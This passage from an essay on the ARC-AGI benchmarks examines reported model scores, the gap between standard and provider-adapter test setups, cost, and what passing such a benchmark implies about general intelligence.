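### The ARC scores

In 2024, five years after ARC-AGI-1 was released, ordinary language models still did poorly on it, with GPT-4o scoring 5%. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces.

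ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet set up with Mike Knoop to run the benchmarks, has since released two more versions. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but requires more reasoning steps. A typical puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first version. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of games without instructions. The table compares early scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2, and most of the scores come from ARC Prize's list of results.

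| Version | Launched | Early score | GPT-6.2 in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the setup |

Smaller systems have improved too. In the 2026 ARC Prize competition, whose results came out on December 4, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 with open-source systems that run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics processors for twelve hours.

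ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's definition because it scores efficiency directly. In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. For each completed level, the score is roughly

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions taken by a typical person who completed the level and a is the number taken by the AI. If h is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

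ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A model that scored 60% could therefore do better than the average tester and still look far below the human level of 100%.

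Counting actions also leaves out how much money a run costs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the better of two test setups. That run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 hidden games. The human testers earned about $18 for each game they solved, so GPT-6 Astra was about 18 times as expensive. The score also excludes how much a model learned before the test, although prior knowledge is part of Chollet's formula.

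### One model, two scores

Much of the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores comes from what the model can remember. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had officially scored only 7.8%. The standard test software deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages when the record of play became too long.

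OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised its long histories instead of cutting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted such settings if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to all of a provider's customers. He also wanted testers to report the settings and the cost.

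ARC Prize now distinguishes two setups. The standard setup is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, uses the provider's own methods for preserving reasoning and summarising long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. With its reasoning setting off, it still scored 96.7% with the adapter.

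These differences can reverse a ranking. On the standard setup, Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, by 81.2% to 70.3%. On ARC Prize's list, which doesn't name the setups but presumably uses adapter scores for these models, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100% to 97.72%. Comparing scores from different setups is even more misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. On that setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

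If someone defines a capability as scoring at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra has that capability only with the adapter. The definition therefore has to specify the setup before anyone can determine whether the model has the capability.

Harding and Sharadin advise testing each model under its best conditions, which favours the adapter. The human testers could remember their own reasoning, so deleting a model's reasoning also makes the comparison with people less fair. The standard setup, however, is better for comparing models without their providers' memory software, and ARC Prize expects a future AGI to succeed on it.

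A definition also has to exclude some kinds of help. When researchers at Duke University wrote software to help models play a few of the games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that a score obtained with such software partly measures its designers' intelligence. General memory features are different, because providers build them for all kinds of work.

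The amount of computation matters for the same reason. The pass mark for ARC-AGI-1 was 85%, and the December 2024 version of o3 reached it only when it used 172 times as much computation as in a run that fell short.

### Three responses to a pass

When a model passes a benchmark, people can say that the model has the capability, that the benchmark never measured the capability, or that the claim was only about the benchmark. Each response affects what they can say about other results.

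Anyone who defines general intelligence by a benchmark has to accept that a model that passes it is generally intelligent, even if the model then fails at something easy. If the definition had been 85% on ARC-AGI-1, o3 would have counted as generally intelligent in December 2024. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the next year scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles have the same format. A supporter of the definition would have to say that a generally intelligent system could fail almost all of these puzzles. The ten-domain battery's designers would similarly have to accept that any system scoring 100 was generally intelligent.

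The second response requires an idea of intelligence that doesn't depend on the benchmark. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, disputes the claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and denies that success on ARC would prove it. He expects the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where answers can be checked. His version of the response is useful because this prediction could turn out to be wrong.

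There is some evidence that high ARC scores don't require general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in the 2026 competition. That is close to the 37.6% that ARC Prize reported in December 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, then the best commercial model it had verified. The two systems faced different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is rough, but few people would call them similarly intelligent.

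People who give the second response also have to be consistent about low scores. If ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure general intelligence, the scores below 1% in March 2026 weren't evidence that models lacked it. They can avoid this conclusion by treating a pass as necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. In Sunehag's terms, the test would be complete but not sound. Even then, a low score is informative only if the setup is fair. GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows how much deleting a model's reasoning can lower performance.

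The third response is the safest, because a claim such as "GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter" will remain true whatever the model fails at next. But it implies nothing about intelligence, or even about other games. Someone who claims only this has no reason to regard ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 as tests of the same property, and should drop "AGI" from the benchmarks' names.

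### Why ARC's makers keep replacing it

ARC Prize has combined the first two responses. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says ARC-AGI-1 detected the first language models that could reason about unfamiliar problems, and it treats progress on ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation that current models reason well. In this account, the earlier benchmarks measured real abilities that models later acquired.

The same paper also suggests that models passed partly by practising. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence that ARC material was in the training data, the paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. Both explanations may be partly true, but the more the scores came from practice on similar puzzles, the weaker they are as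 evidence that models can handle unfamiliar ones.

Officially, the series gets new versions because it measures the gap between current AI and human-level AGI, which the paper calls "definitionally a moving target". ARC-AGI-2 was meant to test longer chains of reasoning, and ARC-AGI-3 added exploring, choosing goals and planning. When GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but didn't claim that the model was AGI. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and a narrow format, and that it had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

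ARC Prize can replace a benchmark that systems have passed without changing its definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Because the definition covers any skill, no finite set of benchmarks can establish that a system meets it, but one skill that people learn more efficiently is enough to show that it doesn't. Each new version of the benchmark is a search for such a skill.

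For this defence to work, every new version has to test something that people can do. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test the ability to create new ideas. If most people can't do its tasks either, an AI system's failure will be weak evidence of whether it can learn as efficiently as a typical person.
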